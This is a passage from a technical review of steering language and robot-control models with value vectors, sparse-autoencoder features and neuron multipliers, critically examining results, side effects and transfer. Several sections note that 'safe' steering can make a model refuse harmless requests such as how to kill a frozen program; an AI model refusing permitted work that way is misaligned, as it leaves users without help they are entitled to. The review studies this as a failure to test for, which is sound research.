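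The second version replaces the formula with a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Its inputs are the current coefficients of ten chosen vectors, their most recent changes, the strengths it applied at the previous step and how far the run has progressed. It outputs a separate coefficient for each vector. The reward combines height or speed with task completion. Babu and colleagues trained a separate network for each task, using the PID controller's output as a starting point.

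The extra computation is small. An average step took 0.187 seconds without steering, 0.202 with the PID controller and 0.209 with the trained one.

### Results against constant strength

Babu and colleagues tested both controllers on versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned for each of four LIBERO suites, with 20 runs per task. The baseline fixed ten vectors at 5, 10 or 20. Averaging their results over the four suites gives these figures:

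| Method | Success, height steering | Change in average height | Success, speed steering | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.4% | none | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Constant 5 | 70.8% | −0.1 cm | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Constant 10 | 71.3% | −0.3 cm | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Constant 20 | 27.4% | −3.6 cm | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | −0.1 cm | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
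| Trained controller | 73.9% | −0.5 cm | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

Both controllers kept task success near or above the unsteered rate, while a constant strength of 20 nearly eliminated success in speed steering. But average height and speed hardly changed under the controllers, so the table gives little evidence that they steered the robot. A method that did nothing would look almost as good as the PID controller. In height steering, constant strengths of 5 and 10 didn't harm success either, but they also didn't raise the arm.

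The choice of vectors may explain the lack of effect. Babu and colleagues searched for vectors matching "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", and kept the ten that fitted best. If a group includes both "up" and "down" vectors, giving them all the same coefficient pushes in opposite directions. The trained controller can avoid this by setting each coefficient separately, but it didn't raise the average height any more than the PID controller did.

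Babu and colleagues prefer other measures because average height includes the time the arm spends grasping objects near the table. One of these, the area above a threshold, adds up height above a fixed level over the whole run. However, a failed run that continues to the step limit has more time to accumulate area. In a test on another model, X-VLA, a constant of 20 raised the area from 162 to 627, while average height fell by 2 cm and success fell from 59% to 25%. Longer failed runs would explain the larger area better than a higher arm would.

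In speed steering, the robot succeeded more often with the trained controller than without steering. The difference is about two standard errors, with 800 runs each, so it could be real. The controller's reward included completing the task, so it may have learned small corrections, unrelated to speed, that help the robot finish.

A separate set of pick-and-place tasks, BridgeData V2, provides stronger evidence for the controllers. The trained controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 48.9%. A constant strength of 20 raised speed to 25.2 cm/s, but success fell to 14.9%. This is the trade-off the method is meant to achieve, although a constant strength chosen to give the same 21.4 cm/s would have been a fairer comparison.

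The LIBERO-Long results are also relevant to the original speed experiment, which used the same ten tasks. With a constant value of 20, the arm moved 13% faster than without steering but completed the task in 3 of 200 runs. The vectors were probably not the original "fast" ones, but the result shows that displacement can increase even when the robot almost always fails.

Both Babu and colleagues and Tcheng and Zhu fixed "up"-type vectors at 10 on LIBERO-Goal. In height steering, success fell only from 77.5% to 77.0% in the first study, but from 97% to 68% in the second. Part of the reason may be that Tcheng and Zhu used 20 vectors instead of ten. If the vectors point in similar directions, using twice as many doubles the push, making it comparable to fixing ten vectors at 20, which lowered success to 41% in the first study.

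### Deciding when to steer

In *SteerAct*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make robots succeed more often by steering with sparse-autoencoder features instead of value vectors. They chose how strongly to steer separately from when to steer. For each task, they picked one feature whose activity over time differed between successful and failed runs. During a new run, they steered only when they had enough evidence to compare the feature's recent activity with the earlier runs and it looked more like the failures.

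On nine simulated tasks, adapting the steering strength gave an average success rate of 77.7%, compared with 69.0% for the unsteered model. Constant strengths of 1 and 2, with the same rules for when to steer, gave 75.8% and 75.7%, so a constant strength achieved most of the gain.

Timing made a larger difference on another set of eight tasks. The full method raised success from 23.6% without steering to 36.1%, but removing its rules for when to steer lowered success to 22.4%. This suggests trying a simple on-off rule for value vectors, such as switching off "high" vectors while the gripper closes around an object, before trying a full controller.

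### Steering a navigation model

Makowski and colleagues tested value vectors on DualVLN, the model that follows directions through buildings. It combines a vision-language model with a separate component that generates the path. The vision-language model writes movements as arrow symbols rather than words such as "forward" and "left".

Besides promoting "forward" and suppressing "turn", they tried promoting "left" and suppressing "right" at the same strengths. These are the changes in each movement over the five episodes:

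| Movement | "Forward" promoted, "turn" suppressed | "Left" promoted, "right" suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Left turns | −19.3% | +7.8% |
| Right turns | −0.8% | −3.0% |
| Forward movements | +3.2% | +0.8% |

All six changes are in the expected direction, if the "left" and "right" vectors were not meant to affect forward movement, but they differ greatly in size. Suppressing "turn" greatly reduced left turns but barely changed right turns, and the second combination also affected left turns more than right ones.

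The percentages are probably relative changes in the number of each movement. If they were changes in each movement's share of the total, the three changes for each combination should add up to roughly zero, unless the model stopped much more or less often, but those for the first combination add up to −16.9. Relative changes are unreliable when the counts are small. For example, if the five episodes contained 40 left turns, the 7.8% increase would be about three more turns.

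One possible reason for the imbalance is that the routes needed few right turns, which left little to suppress. Another is that "right" also has meanings unrelated to direction, as in "right answer", so some of its vectors may have had nothing to do with turning. Promoting "right" and suppressing "left" on the same routes would help distinguish these explanations.

Five episodes without error bars are too few to establish the size of any of these effects. The test also had no random vectors or prompting baseline, and Makowski and colleagues did not report whether the steered model still reached its destination. The results only suggest that value vectors can influence a model whose outputs don't include the chosen words.

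A much more striking result in the same paper used contrastive steering, so it is not evidence for upweighting value vectors. Makowski and colleagues computed a vector from the hidden states of another navigation model, AwareVLN, by comparing cases where it reasoned in words before moving with cases where it moved directly. Adding this vector made the model reason more often, and success on a physical robot rose from 37.2% to 74.4%.

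The researchers also switched steering on only after an operator saw the unsteered robot fail, so the steered model got a second chance that the unsteered model did not. The published percentages match 43 trials, in which the robot succeeded 16 times without steering and then in 16 of the 27 failed cases after steering was switched on. It might have succeeded in some of those 27 cases on a second attempt without steering. A random vector did not increase reasoning in simulation, but the physical test had no random-vector control.

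### Steering the part that produces movements

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reproduced the value-vector projection of Häon and colleagues as a baseline for tests on a physical robot arm. A fine-tuned π0.5 controlled the arm, which had to approach either red or yellow chips as instructed. Jin and colleagues' main experiments steered sparse-autoencoder features instead.

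Value-vector steering could be weaker in π0.5 than in π0-FAST because a separate component, the action expert, produces π0.5's movements as continuous values. Vectors in the language part can therefore affect the movements only indirectly.

Jin and colleagues also steered sparse-autoencoder features in the action expert itself. When they suppressed selected features in the action expert's layer 17 more strongly, the physical arm stayed farther from the chips named in the instruction. In simulation, they multiplied one feature's activation by 1.5 and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. The lift increased by an average of 6.1 cm and 7.2 cm on two tasks, and the robot succeeded in every run (30 of one task and 20 of the other).

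Changing a robot's activations can therefore make it lift an object noticeably higher without stopping it from finishing the task. Multiplying may have helped, because it makes the change proportional to the feature's normal activity. Jin and colleagues also tried six features on each task and chose these for their effects. One of the two successful features came from a random sample, so they would not have found it using a label or list of words.

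## Finding unintended changes in behaviour

The robot in Jin and colleagues' simulation lifted the bowl higher and still finished its task, but this result doesn't show what else the steering changed. A language model with upweighted "safe" vectors might refuse harmless requests or get worse at arithmetic, and a toxicity test would reveal neither. Finding these unintended effects takes separate tests, which are easier to choose if you know how the effects arise.

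### How the effects spread

One cause of unintended changes is that a neuron can help represent several concepts. Zhang and colleagues explain that networks represent each concept as its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others, and that a value vector can point partly along several of these directions.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) matched 80 concepts to the neurons of OpenVLA-OFT. In the last layer, 7,245 of the 11,008 neurons matched "in" and 6,727 matched "on", so at least 2,964 must have matched both. The matching rule was probably loose, since it selected about two thirds of the layer for "in" alone.

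A vector with one clear meaning can also overlap with the vectors for other concepts. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and two value vectors of length 1 are

$$v_{\text{careful}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = (0.6,\ 0.8).$$

The vectors for "careful" and "refuse" have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Raising the coefficient of "careful" by 5 changes the residual stream by (5, 0). The component of this change along "refuse" is 5 × 0.6 = 3, even though the coefficient of "refuse" has not changed.

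Lowering the coefficient of "refuse" by 3 would cancel the overlap. The total change would then be (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along "refuse", but the push along "careful" would fall from 5 to 3.2. In general, cancelling an overlap with cosine similarity $\rho$ keeps a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the intended push. This correction also requires knowing which vector to cancel.

Later layers then respond to the altered residual stream, sometimes abruptly. For example, a later neuron might have the key (0.6, 0.8) and activate only when its key's product with the residual stream exceeds 2. If the residual stream is (0, 1), the product is 0.8 and the neuron stays off. Raising "careful" by 1 gives a product of 1.4, which is still too low to activate it. Raising "careful" by 5 gives 3.8 and switches the neuron on, a side effect that a test at low strength would have missed.

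A constant push also acts at every token, so if caution matters at one token in 50, the other 49 receive the same push. Some moments are more sensitive than others. When Grant and colleagues switched off sparse-autoencoder features in GR00T N1.5, a model for humanoid robots, only early in a task, success fell by 29.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 30.5 points when they switched them off throughout. Switching them off only in the middle or only at the end lowered success by about 14 points.

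Finally, a large push moves the model's activations outside the range seen in training. Grant and colleagues studied an extreme case by recording activations from π0.5's action expert during one task and inserting them during another. They measured how unusual the inserted activations were with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. In layer 16, the average distance was 18.0 for normal activations and 46.9 for inserted ones. Only 0.4% of the inserted activations fell within the range that covers 95% of normal ones.

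Even so, the arm moved coherently and followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 runs. With random vectors of the same length, the arm followed that path no more often than chance, and its success at the instructed task fell from 95% to 30% on one set of tasks and from 92% to zero on another. Being outside the normal range is therefore a warning, but the direction of the change determines whether the model does something else competently or stops working.

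### What to check

Each of these causes calls for a different test. Someone who upweights "safe" vectors in a language model could run these checks:

| What to check | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Perplexity on ordinary text, and ratings of the model's own text | Repetition or broken sentences |
| General ability | Questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and following instructions | Damage to neurons that many tasks share |
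| Closely related concepts | How often the model apologises, hesitates or gives warnings | Overlap with nearby vectors |
| The opposite concept | Whether it can still describe a danger accurately when asked | Vectors that promote opposites together, or suppression of useful content |
| Unrelated behaviour | Length of replies, choice of language, opinions | A second role that the top tokens did not show |
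| Refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones such as "How do I kill a frozen program?" | Refusing too much, or weaker safety training |

For a robot, the equivalent checks include task success, collisions, and aspects of movement that the vectors were not meant to affect, such as height when the target is speed. The checks should cover several tasks, because the loss of task success in Tcheng and Zhu's retest varied greatly between tasks.

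The procedure is then as follows:

1. Decide in advance how much loss is acceptable on each check.
2. Run all the checks on the unsteered model.
3. Run them on the steered model at several strengths, which can be the same ones as in the tuning sweep. Include one above the intended strength to see how close the model is to breaking down.
4. Repeat this with several groups of random vectors that change the residual stream by the same amount.
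5. Compare the results item by item, and repeat any surprising result on new inputs.

Comparison with random vectors helps to identify the cause of an unintended change. If "safe" vectors and random vectors both lower maths scores by six points, the cause is probably the steering strength, and reducing it should help. If only the "safe" vectors make the model refuse harmless questions, the cause is more likely to be what those vectors represent, and choosing different ones may work better.

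Comparing item by item makes the tests more sensitive. Suppose a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly, and steering turns 40 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. The score falls by four points. Treating the two runs as independent gives a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the fall could easily be chance. But only the 60 changed answers carry information about the difference, and the appropriate statistic is

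$$z = \frac{40-20}{\sqrt{40+20}} \approx 2.6,$$

which is unlikely to be chance. The count also shows that steering changed 12% of the answers, three times as many as the fall in the score suggests.

Running many checks creates false alarms. Even if steering changed nothing, 20 checks at the usual 5% level would produce one significant result on average, which is why the last step requires new inputs.

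### Why perplexity is not enough

Perplexity was the only measure of damage in the GPT-2 experiment. Because it averages over tokens, it can miss a serious change at a few important ones. Suppose a maths answer has 100 tokens, and only the final number determines whether it is right. If steering cuts the probability of that number from 80% to 11% and leaves the probabilities of the other tokens unchanged, perplexity rises by just 2%.

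Improvements can also cancel losses. If steering makes some words in the test text more likely and others less likely, perplexity may barely move even though the model's predictions have changed throughout. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the steered model's whole probability distribution with the original one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL} = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

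where $p$ is the original distribution over possible next tokens and $q$ is the steered one. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so changes at different tokens cannot cancel.

Both measures cover only behaviour that the test text elicits. An encyclopedia article contains no requests that the model might refuse, so it is of little use for testing refusals. A perplexity test can also miss errors that build up as the model writes, because the model reads real text instead of its own. When it generates text, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one bad token can lead to more.

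Grant and colleagues found that an intervention can score well on an average measure and still severely damage behaviour. They replaced activations in π0.5 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, averaged over the 50 positions where the model plans its actions. The reconstruction captured over 95% of the variance, but task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the information that distinguishes approaching an object from holding it.

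### Putting a price on each neuron

*CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, October 2026), short for Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering, measures this kind of damage before steering. It gives every feed-forward neuron its own multiplier and weighs how much changing the neuron would help against how much it would disturb the model's output on ordinary text.

Let $c_j$ be the multiplier for neuron $j$, where 1 means no change, and let $\Delta_j = c_j - 1$. The benefit comes from a gradient $g_j$, which estimates how much a small rise in $c_j$ would help to promote or suppress chosen words in the model's responses. For safety, these are words of refusal such as "not ethical". The price is

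$$F_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial c_j}\right)^2\right],$$

where $x$ is a passage from Wikipedia and $y$ is a continuation that the unsteered model wrote. A neuron is expensive if scaling it would strongly change the probability of what the model would normally write. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j F_j \Delta_j^2$, if the neurons' effects don't interact. The largest benefit for a given total price comes from setting

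$$\Delta_j \propto \frac{g_j}{F_j + \lambda}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ prevents extreme changes to neurons with very low prices. For example, if two neurons have the same benefit but prices of 1 and 9, and $\lambda$ is 1, the method changes the first five times as much as the second.

Wu and colleagues tested whether a larger change in a model's output distribution predicts a larger loss of general ability. They grouped neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by how much they affect the output distribution, then doubled the activations of one group of 8,000 at a time. The groups that changed the distribution more also lowered general ability more.

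The formula also shows why moderate strengths often give a better trade-off. The benefit grows in proportion to the strength, but the damage grows with its square, so halving the strength should keep half the benefit with a quarter of the damage, as long as both approximations hold.

These estimates of disruption do not apply directly to upweighting. Multiplying a neuron's coefficient has little effect if it is usually near zero, but fixing that coefficient at 10 could be very disruptive. A more suitable estimate would use the derivative with respect to an amount added to the coefficient at every token.

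Separate damage estimates for each neuron also ignore how neurons act together. If ten neurons have the same effect on the output, changing them all equally has ten times the effect of changing one and does 100 times the damage, but adding up the separate estimates gives only ten times the damage. Hand-picked vectors usually share a theme, so the sum of their estimates could be much too low.

### How much ability neuron steering cost

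Wu and colleagues compared CANS with other methods on three Llama models, one for each behaviour, and on Qwen3-4B. They measured general ability as the average of three tests with about 550 items each, covering instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. The results for the Llama models are below, with each steering method at the setting that most reduced the unwanted behaviour. All figures are percentages:

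| Method | Successful attacks | Ability | Toxic prompts | Ability | False answers | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14.00 | 68.87 | 37.33 | 36.48 | 17.75 | 73.07 |
| CANS | 1.00 | 65.31 | 16.50 | 37.89 | 0.75 | 73.01 |
| Equal scaling, without prices | 1.25 | 60.31 | 17.00 | 36.15 | 3.25 | 68.77 |
| AurA | 0.00 | 12.25 | 21.50 | 35.22 | 17.00 | 72.54 |
| H-Neurons | 8.25 | 63.64 | 32.33 | 34.89 | 0.25 | 55.65 |
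| Contrastive vector | 14.75 | 60.23 | 34.50 | 35.43 | 14.75 | 70.57 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.75 | 65.07 | 17.83 | 34.64 | 12.00 | 71.53 |

AurA and H-Neurons are earlier methods that weaken neurons associated with bad responses. AurA stopped every attack in the safety test, but the model's ability fell from 68.87% to 12.25%. A model this badly damaged can't give useful help with any request, harmful or not. AurA was designed to reduce toxicity, where the loss was only about a point.

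Selecting very few neurons does not guarantee a narrow effect. H-Neurons switched off 68 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 0.015% of the total, and nearly eliminated false answers. But it did serious damage even in the area it was meant for, where ability fell by 17.42 points.

In Llama-2-7B, switching off 125 neurons linked to toxicity lowered the ability score from 36.48% to 21.82% but barely changed toxicity. The same procedure with 105 neurons in Qwen3-4B did no measurable harm, a difference that the number of neurons would not have predicted.

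The version of CANS without prices scales the 8,000 neurons with the largest estimated benefit, all by the same factor. At a setting that left Llama-3's ability at 65.82%, 5.25% of attacks still succeeded. With prices, CANS left ability at nearly the same level, 65.31%, and only 1% of attacks succeeded.

On Qwen3-4B, CANS reduced successful attacks from 15.50% to 1.75% and lowered the ability score by 1.11 points. The standard error of an ability score is roughly one point, so this loss could be due to chance. Llama-3's 3.56-point loss is less likely to be. CANS reduced Qwen3-4B's false answers only slightly, from 32.50% to 29.75%.

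The comparison has some weaknesses. Wu and colleagues chose the strongest setting using the same test results they reported, and they decided when to stop fine-tuning by comparing it with CANS. They also did not specifically test whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, although the safety version makes refusal words more likely. The instruction-following test would detect a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses only requests like how to kill a frozen program.

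These results are for single neurons, the same units that people upweight by hand. But Wu and colleagues selected the neurons by gradients or classifiers instead of by the words they promote, and several of the methods weaken neurons. The results show how easily neuron steering can harm other abilities, but not how much harm upweighting ten "safe" vectors would do.

### Evidence from sparse-autoencoder features

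Work on sparse-autoencoder features also raises concern about off-target effects. Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied whether steering such features could reduce social bias. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Durmus and colleagues found targeted steering often caused unpredictable behaviour and harmed the model's general abilities.

Da Silva and colleagues then tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that results varied widely. One method, DoLa, tries to make answers more truthful by favouring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised Llama 7B's score from 0.41 to 0.52 but lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 0.63 to 0.46. A steering method can harm even the quality it is meant to improve, so the checks have to use the model that someone plans to steer.

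For robots, the most extensive evidence comes from Grant and colleagues, who ran over 420,000 trials on five vision-language-action models and one model without language. In one set of experiments, they switched off a single sparse-autoencoder feature and measured the change in task success. Success did not change in 28% of concept and task combinations in SmolVLA, 54% in π0.5, 59% in GR00T N1.5, 82% in X-VLA and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT.

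In most layers of the action-producing parts of π0.5 and GR00T, at least 40% of combinations lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. In the other three models, this share was below 10% in almost every layer. In SmolVLA, few combinations caused drops this large, but few had no effect either, so most had a moderate effect.

Changing the features' strength had an equally wide range of effects. Multiplying features by −3, which reverses and triples them, lowered task success by 84 points for π0.5's action expert but by only 6 for OpenVLA-OFT. Multiplying by 9 lowered GR00T's task success by 68 points, and multiplying by 5 lowered SmolVLA's by 3. Because the multipliers differed, these last two results don't show that GR00T is more fragile than SmolVLA.

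Grant and colleagues also found that an intervention can do damage before it has its intended effect. They blended activations recorded during one task into π0.5's action expert while it did another. With no blending, the robot completed the instructed task in 34 of 35 runs. At a strength of 25%, it completed the instructed task in 19 runs and followed the recorded task in four. At 50%, it followed the recorded task in 34. Someone who tested only the lower strength and counted only the runs that followed the recorded task might have concluded that the intervention did very little, although it had caused many failures.

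### What features can tell us about neurons

Amplifying a feature is much like upweighting a value vector, so overlap, reactions in later layers and pushes at irrelevant tokens can occur with either method. Mixed concepts are probably a bigger problem for single neurons than for features.

Some of the damage is specific to autoencoders, though. When Grant and colleagues replaced activations in the original OpenVLA with reconstructions, task success fell to zero in every layer except the last, even without steering. Small reconstruction errors were enough to make the model select the wrong action tokens. Value vectors avoid this problem because they involve no reconstruction. Grant and colleagues avoided it in their feature experiments by adding only the change produced by steering, which makes those results more relevant to value vectors.

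Removing a feature and amplifying it can also have different effects. Removal may do nothing because other features carry the same information or because the feature was already inactive, but amplifying the same feature could still severely disrupt the model's behaviour. The high share of harmless removals in OpenVLA-OFT is therefore weak evidence that upweighting is safe, and the severe failures in π0.5 don't prove that it is dangerous. Both results are good reasons to test each model separately.

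### Cases where other abilities survived

Moderate strengths sometimes changed the target behaviour with almost no loss of ability. When Wu and colleagues amplified 8,000 neurons by 10% in Llama-3, without using prices, successful attacks fell from 14% to 9%, while ability fell only from 68.87% to 68.45%. In Qwen3-4B, the same change reduced attacks from 15.50% to 10.25% with no loss of ability. Weakening 8,000 neurons by 20% in Llama-2 lowered the share of toxic prompts from 37.33% to 26%, also with no loss of ability. But amplifying 1,000 neurons by 10% in Llama-3.1 did not reduce false answers, so a low strength can be harmless because it has no useful effect.

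The results for H-Neurons show how the cost builds up. These figures are for the 68 neurons in Llama-3.1:

| Multiplier | False answers | Ability | Ability lost per point of improvement in this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 17.75% | 73.07% | – |
| 0.75 | 12.00% | 71.46% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.75% | 68.35% | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 64.69% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.25% | 55.65% | 3.0 |

The first step removed nearly a third of the false answers and lost 1.61 points, while the last step lost 9.04 points for a smaller improvement. This roughly matches the CANS formula's prediction that damage grows faster than benefit.

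A robot can also keep its skills when the change is well chosen. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler and added one direction to an early layer of its language part. They found the direction by comparing the model's activations with and without the real instruction. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size and 139 for the real instruction.

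None of these successes involved vectors chosen by the words they promote, with coefficients fixed at a high value. Raising a coefficient from 0.1 to 3 multiplies it by 30, whereas the mildest changes to Llama-3 multiplied coefficients by 1.1. These results are a good reason to try strengths well below 3 or 10, but we can't tell from them how low a strength would have to be to leave other abilities intact.

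## Testing transfer to new inputs, tasks, languages and retrained models

Vectors and a steering strength that work well on one set of prompts may fail on other prompts or in the next version of the model. When researchers claim that a steering method generalises, they can mean that it works on new inputs, on new tasks, in other languages, or in a retrained or replacement model. Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others, so each needs its own test.

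### A test for each kind of transfer

Every test has the same structure. The experimenter chooses the vectors and the strength in one setting, then applies them unchanged in another.

| Question | What changes | Example with "safe" vectors in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work on new inputs? | The prompts | Choose the strength on news comments, then test on forum posts or add a system prompt |
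| Does it work on new tasks? | What the model has to do | Choose the strength on text continuation, then test on summaries |
| Does it work in other languages? | The language of the prompts and responses | Choose vectors by English words, then test on Hindi prompts |
| Does it survive retraining? | The model's weights | Fine-tune the model, then fix the same coefficients at the same strength |

The same measure works for all four. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, call it relative steerability. If $s(v_A, B)$ is the effect in setting $B$ of an intervention developed in setting $A$, then

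$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}.$$

The denominator is the effect of an intervention developed in setting $B$. For value vectors, that means searching for vectors and choosing the strength again in $B$.

Suppose "safe" vectors lower the share of toxic text by 20 percentage points in English but only by 4 in Hindi. The vectors may have transferred poorly, or toxic text in Hindi may be hard to reduce with any vectors. To help distinguish these explanations, the original vectors' effect in Hindi can be divided by the effect of vectors chosen specifically for Hindi. If the Hindi vectors lower the share by 5 points, the ratio is 0.8 and the original vectors transferred well. If they lower it by 20 points, the ratio is 0.2 and the original vectors transferred poorly. A ratio near zero means that the effect disappeared, and a negative ratio means that it reversed. When the denominator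 is close to zero, the ratio is meaningless, so it is safer to report both effects. Side effects also need to be measured again in each new setting, because a steering strength that was harmless in one may be harmful in another.

### New inputs

Tan and colleagues tested contrastive vectors rather than value vectors, but their results give reason for caution about any method that applies the same steering to every input. They used 40 sets of two-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy, and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and subtracted the other answer's score from the intended answer's score. They then fitted a straight line to these differences across the seven strengths. A positive slope means that steering works as intended on that question.

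The slopes varied widely, even when the test questions came from the same set as the examples used to compute the vector. In several sets, nearly half of the questions had negative slopes, so steering made the intended answer less likely on those questions. An average can hide this, because if steering raises the score difference by 3 on 55 questions and lowers it by 2 on another 45, the average effect is still +0.75.

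Part of the variation came from the question format. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, but many vectors still worked better for one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between sets. These biases explained much of the variation in some sets but left most of it unexplained in others.

They then changed the prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually kept working, but on average they had less effect, especially in Qwen. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

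In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for the cause by studying 36 sets of such questions in Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between individual pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated the activations of positive and negative examples. Seven styles of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

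Hand-picked value vectors have no training pairs to compare, but the gradient formula from the section on choosing vectors suggests a similar check. In that formula, the effect of upweighting vector $i$ depends on $g \cdot v_i$, where $v_i$ is fixed and $g$, the gradient of the behaviour, varies with the input. If $g \cdot v_i$ is positive for 60 prompts and negative for 40, upweighting the vector will probably shift the behaviour in the wrong direction on many of those 40. Researchers could count the signs before steering, although the estimate is only reliable for small changes.

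The final test should still report the share of inputs that moved in the wrong direction. Tan and colleagues could measure this share without sampling noise because a model's scores for a given question are the same on every run. With randomly sampled text, each prompt needs several continuations with and without steering, because otherwise some prompts will appear to move in the wrong direction by chance.

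A vector can still work after a large change in the inputs. AwareVLN, the navigation model that sometimes reasons in words before moving, reasoned in 12% of decisions with its usual camera. When Makowski and colleagues switched the simulated camera to a fisheye lens at a lower height, the rate fell to 3%. Adding their contrastive vector raised it to 55% at a strength of 1 and to 100% at a strength of 4, while random vectors left it at 3% or below. But this is easier than changing how a robot moves for a whole task, because the vector only had to influence the first token, which determines whether the model reasons or acts.

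### New datasets and new tasks

*From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) tested HONES, a method for steering models that take images and text, on new datasets, which is not the same as testing it on new tasks. The four tasks used were answering questions about a picture, reading text in it, writing a caption, and matching pictures to captions.

HONES calculates how much each neuron adds to the correct answer's score by multiplying the neuron's coefficient by its static score for that answer. It then disrupts the attention heads that matter most for the task and selects the neurons whose contributions fall furthest. It learns a multiplier for each selected neuron from 2,000 images, keeping the rest of the model frozen and penalising changes to the model's output distribution.

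Wang and colleagues applied these multipliers unchanged to other datasets. In a separate test, they kept the same neurons but learned new multipliers from 20% of the new examples. Higher scores are better:

| New dataset | LLaVA-1.5: unsteered | Old multipliers | New multipliers | Qwen2.5-VL: unsteered | Old multipliers | New multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (questions) | 0.610 | 0.616 | 0.628 | 0.632 | 0.636 | 0.641 |
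| TextVQA (reading text) | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.488 | 0.596 | 0.601 | 0.607 |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.163 | 0.165 | 0.169 |
| Flickr30k (matching) | 0.863 | 0.870 | 0.883 | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The old multipliers helped in all eight cases, but on average they achieved only about 30% of the gain from new multipliers in LLaVA and about 40% in Qwen. Learning multipliers for randomly chosen neurons gave almost no improvement, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the larger gains from new multipliers. The choice of neurons therefore transferred better than the multipliers did. If the same is true of upweighting, someone whose "safe" vectors stop working on new prompts should try a few other strengths before looking for new vectors.

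However, each set of multipliers was applied only to the kind of task it was learned on. For example, multipliers learned on one set of questions were applied to another set of questions. Wang and colleagues found that many important neurons served more than one task, and that switching off these shared neurons usually did more harm than switching off neurons specific to one task. Steering for one task is therefore likely to affect others, though not necessarily to help them.

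Results on really new tasks are less encouraging. As earlier sections described, Pan and colleagues' adaptive method made four of seven models worse on a benchmark that includes coding, and fixing "up" vectors at 10 cut a robot's success on held-out tasks from 96% to 63%.

### When the right direction depends on the situation

Even within a single robot task, the same steering vector can help in one situation and do harm in another. For example, if the aim is to bring the gripper closer to a mug, a vector that moves the arm left will help when the mug is on the left but will move the gripper away when the mug is on the right.

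Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that the steering direction should therefore depend on the robot's current state. They tested this with OpenVLA-OFT on a simulated task, putting two mugs on two plates. Unlike the version that Tcheng and Zhu used, this one has a small network, the action head, that turns the last layer's activations directly into the next eight actions. They computed a direction for each state as follows:

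1. Train a linear probe to predict a quantity, such as a mug's height, after a sequence of actions. Its inputs are the model's activations and a mathematical summary of the actions.
2. In the current state, calculate how small changes in the activations would change the actions and, through them, the probe's prediction.
3. Push the activations in the direction that raises the prediction fastest.

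The comparison used a fixed direction, the one that best reads the quantity's current value from the activations. These are the median changes, in millimetres, when the strength went from −8 to 8. Positive numbers mean that steering worked as intended:

| Quantity to increase | Direction for each state | Fixed direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the gripper | +9.8 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
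| Height of the white mug | +12.9 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Height of the yellow-and-white mug | +11.2 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| Closeness of the white mug to the plate | +11.9 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of the yellow-and-white mug to the plate | +12.2 | +3.5 | −0.2 |
| Closeness of the gripper to the white mug | +8.9 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Closeness of the gripper to the yellow-and-white mug | +9.3 | +2.9 | −0.4 |

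With a new direction for each state, the quantity rose steadily with steering strength in 138 of 140 tests. The fixed direction moved four of the seven quantities the wrong way.

This is strong evidence against steering with a direction chosen because it reads a quantity well, but weaker evidence against fixed directions in general. The fixed direction failed even for the gripper's height, although "up" is the same direction wherever the gripper is. The cause may be that reading a quantity and changing it require different directions. A fairer comparison would average the state-specific directions and use the average in every state. The experiment also covered only one task, so it tested transfer to new states and object positions but not to new tasks.

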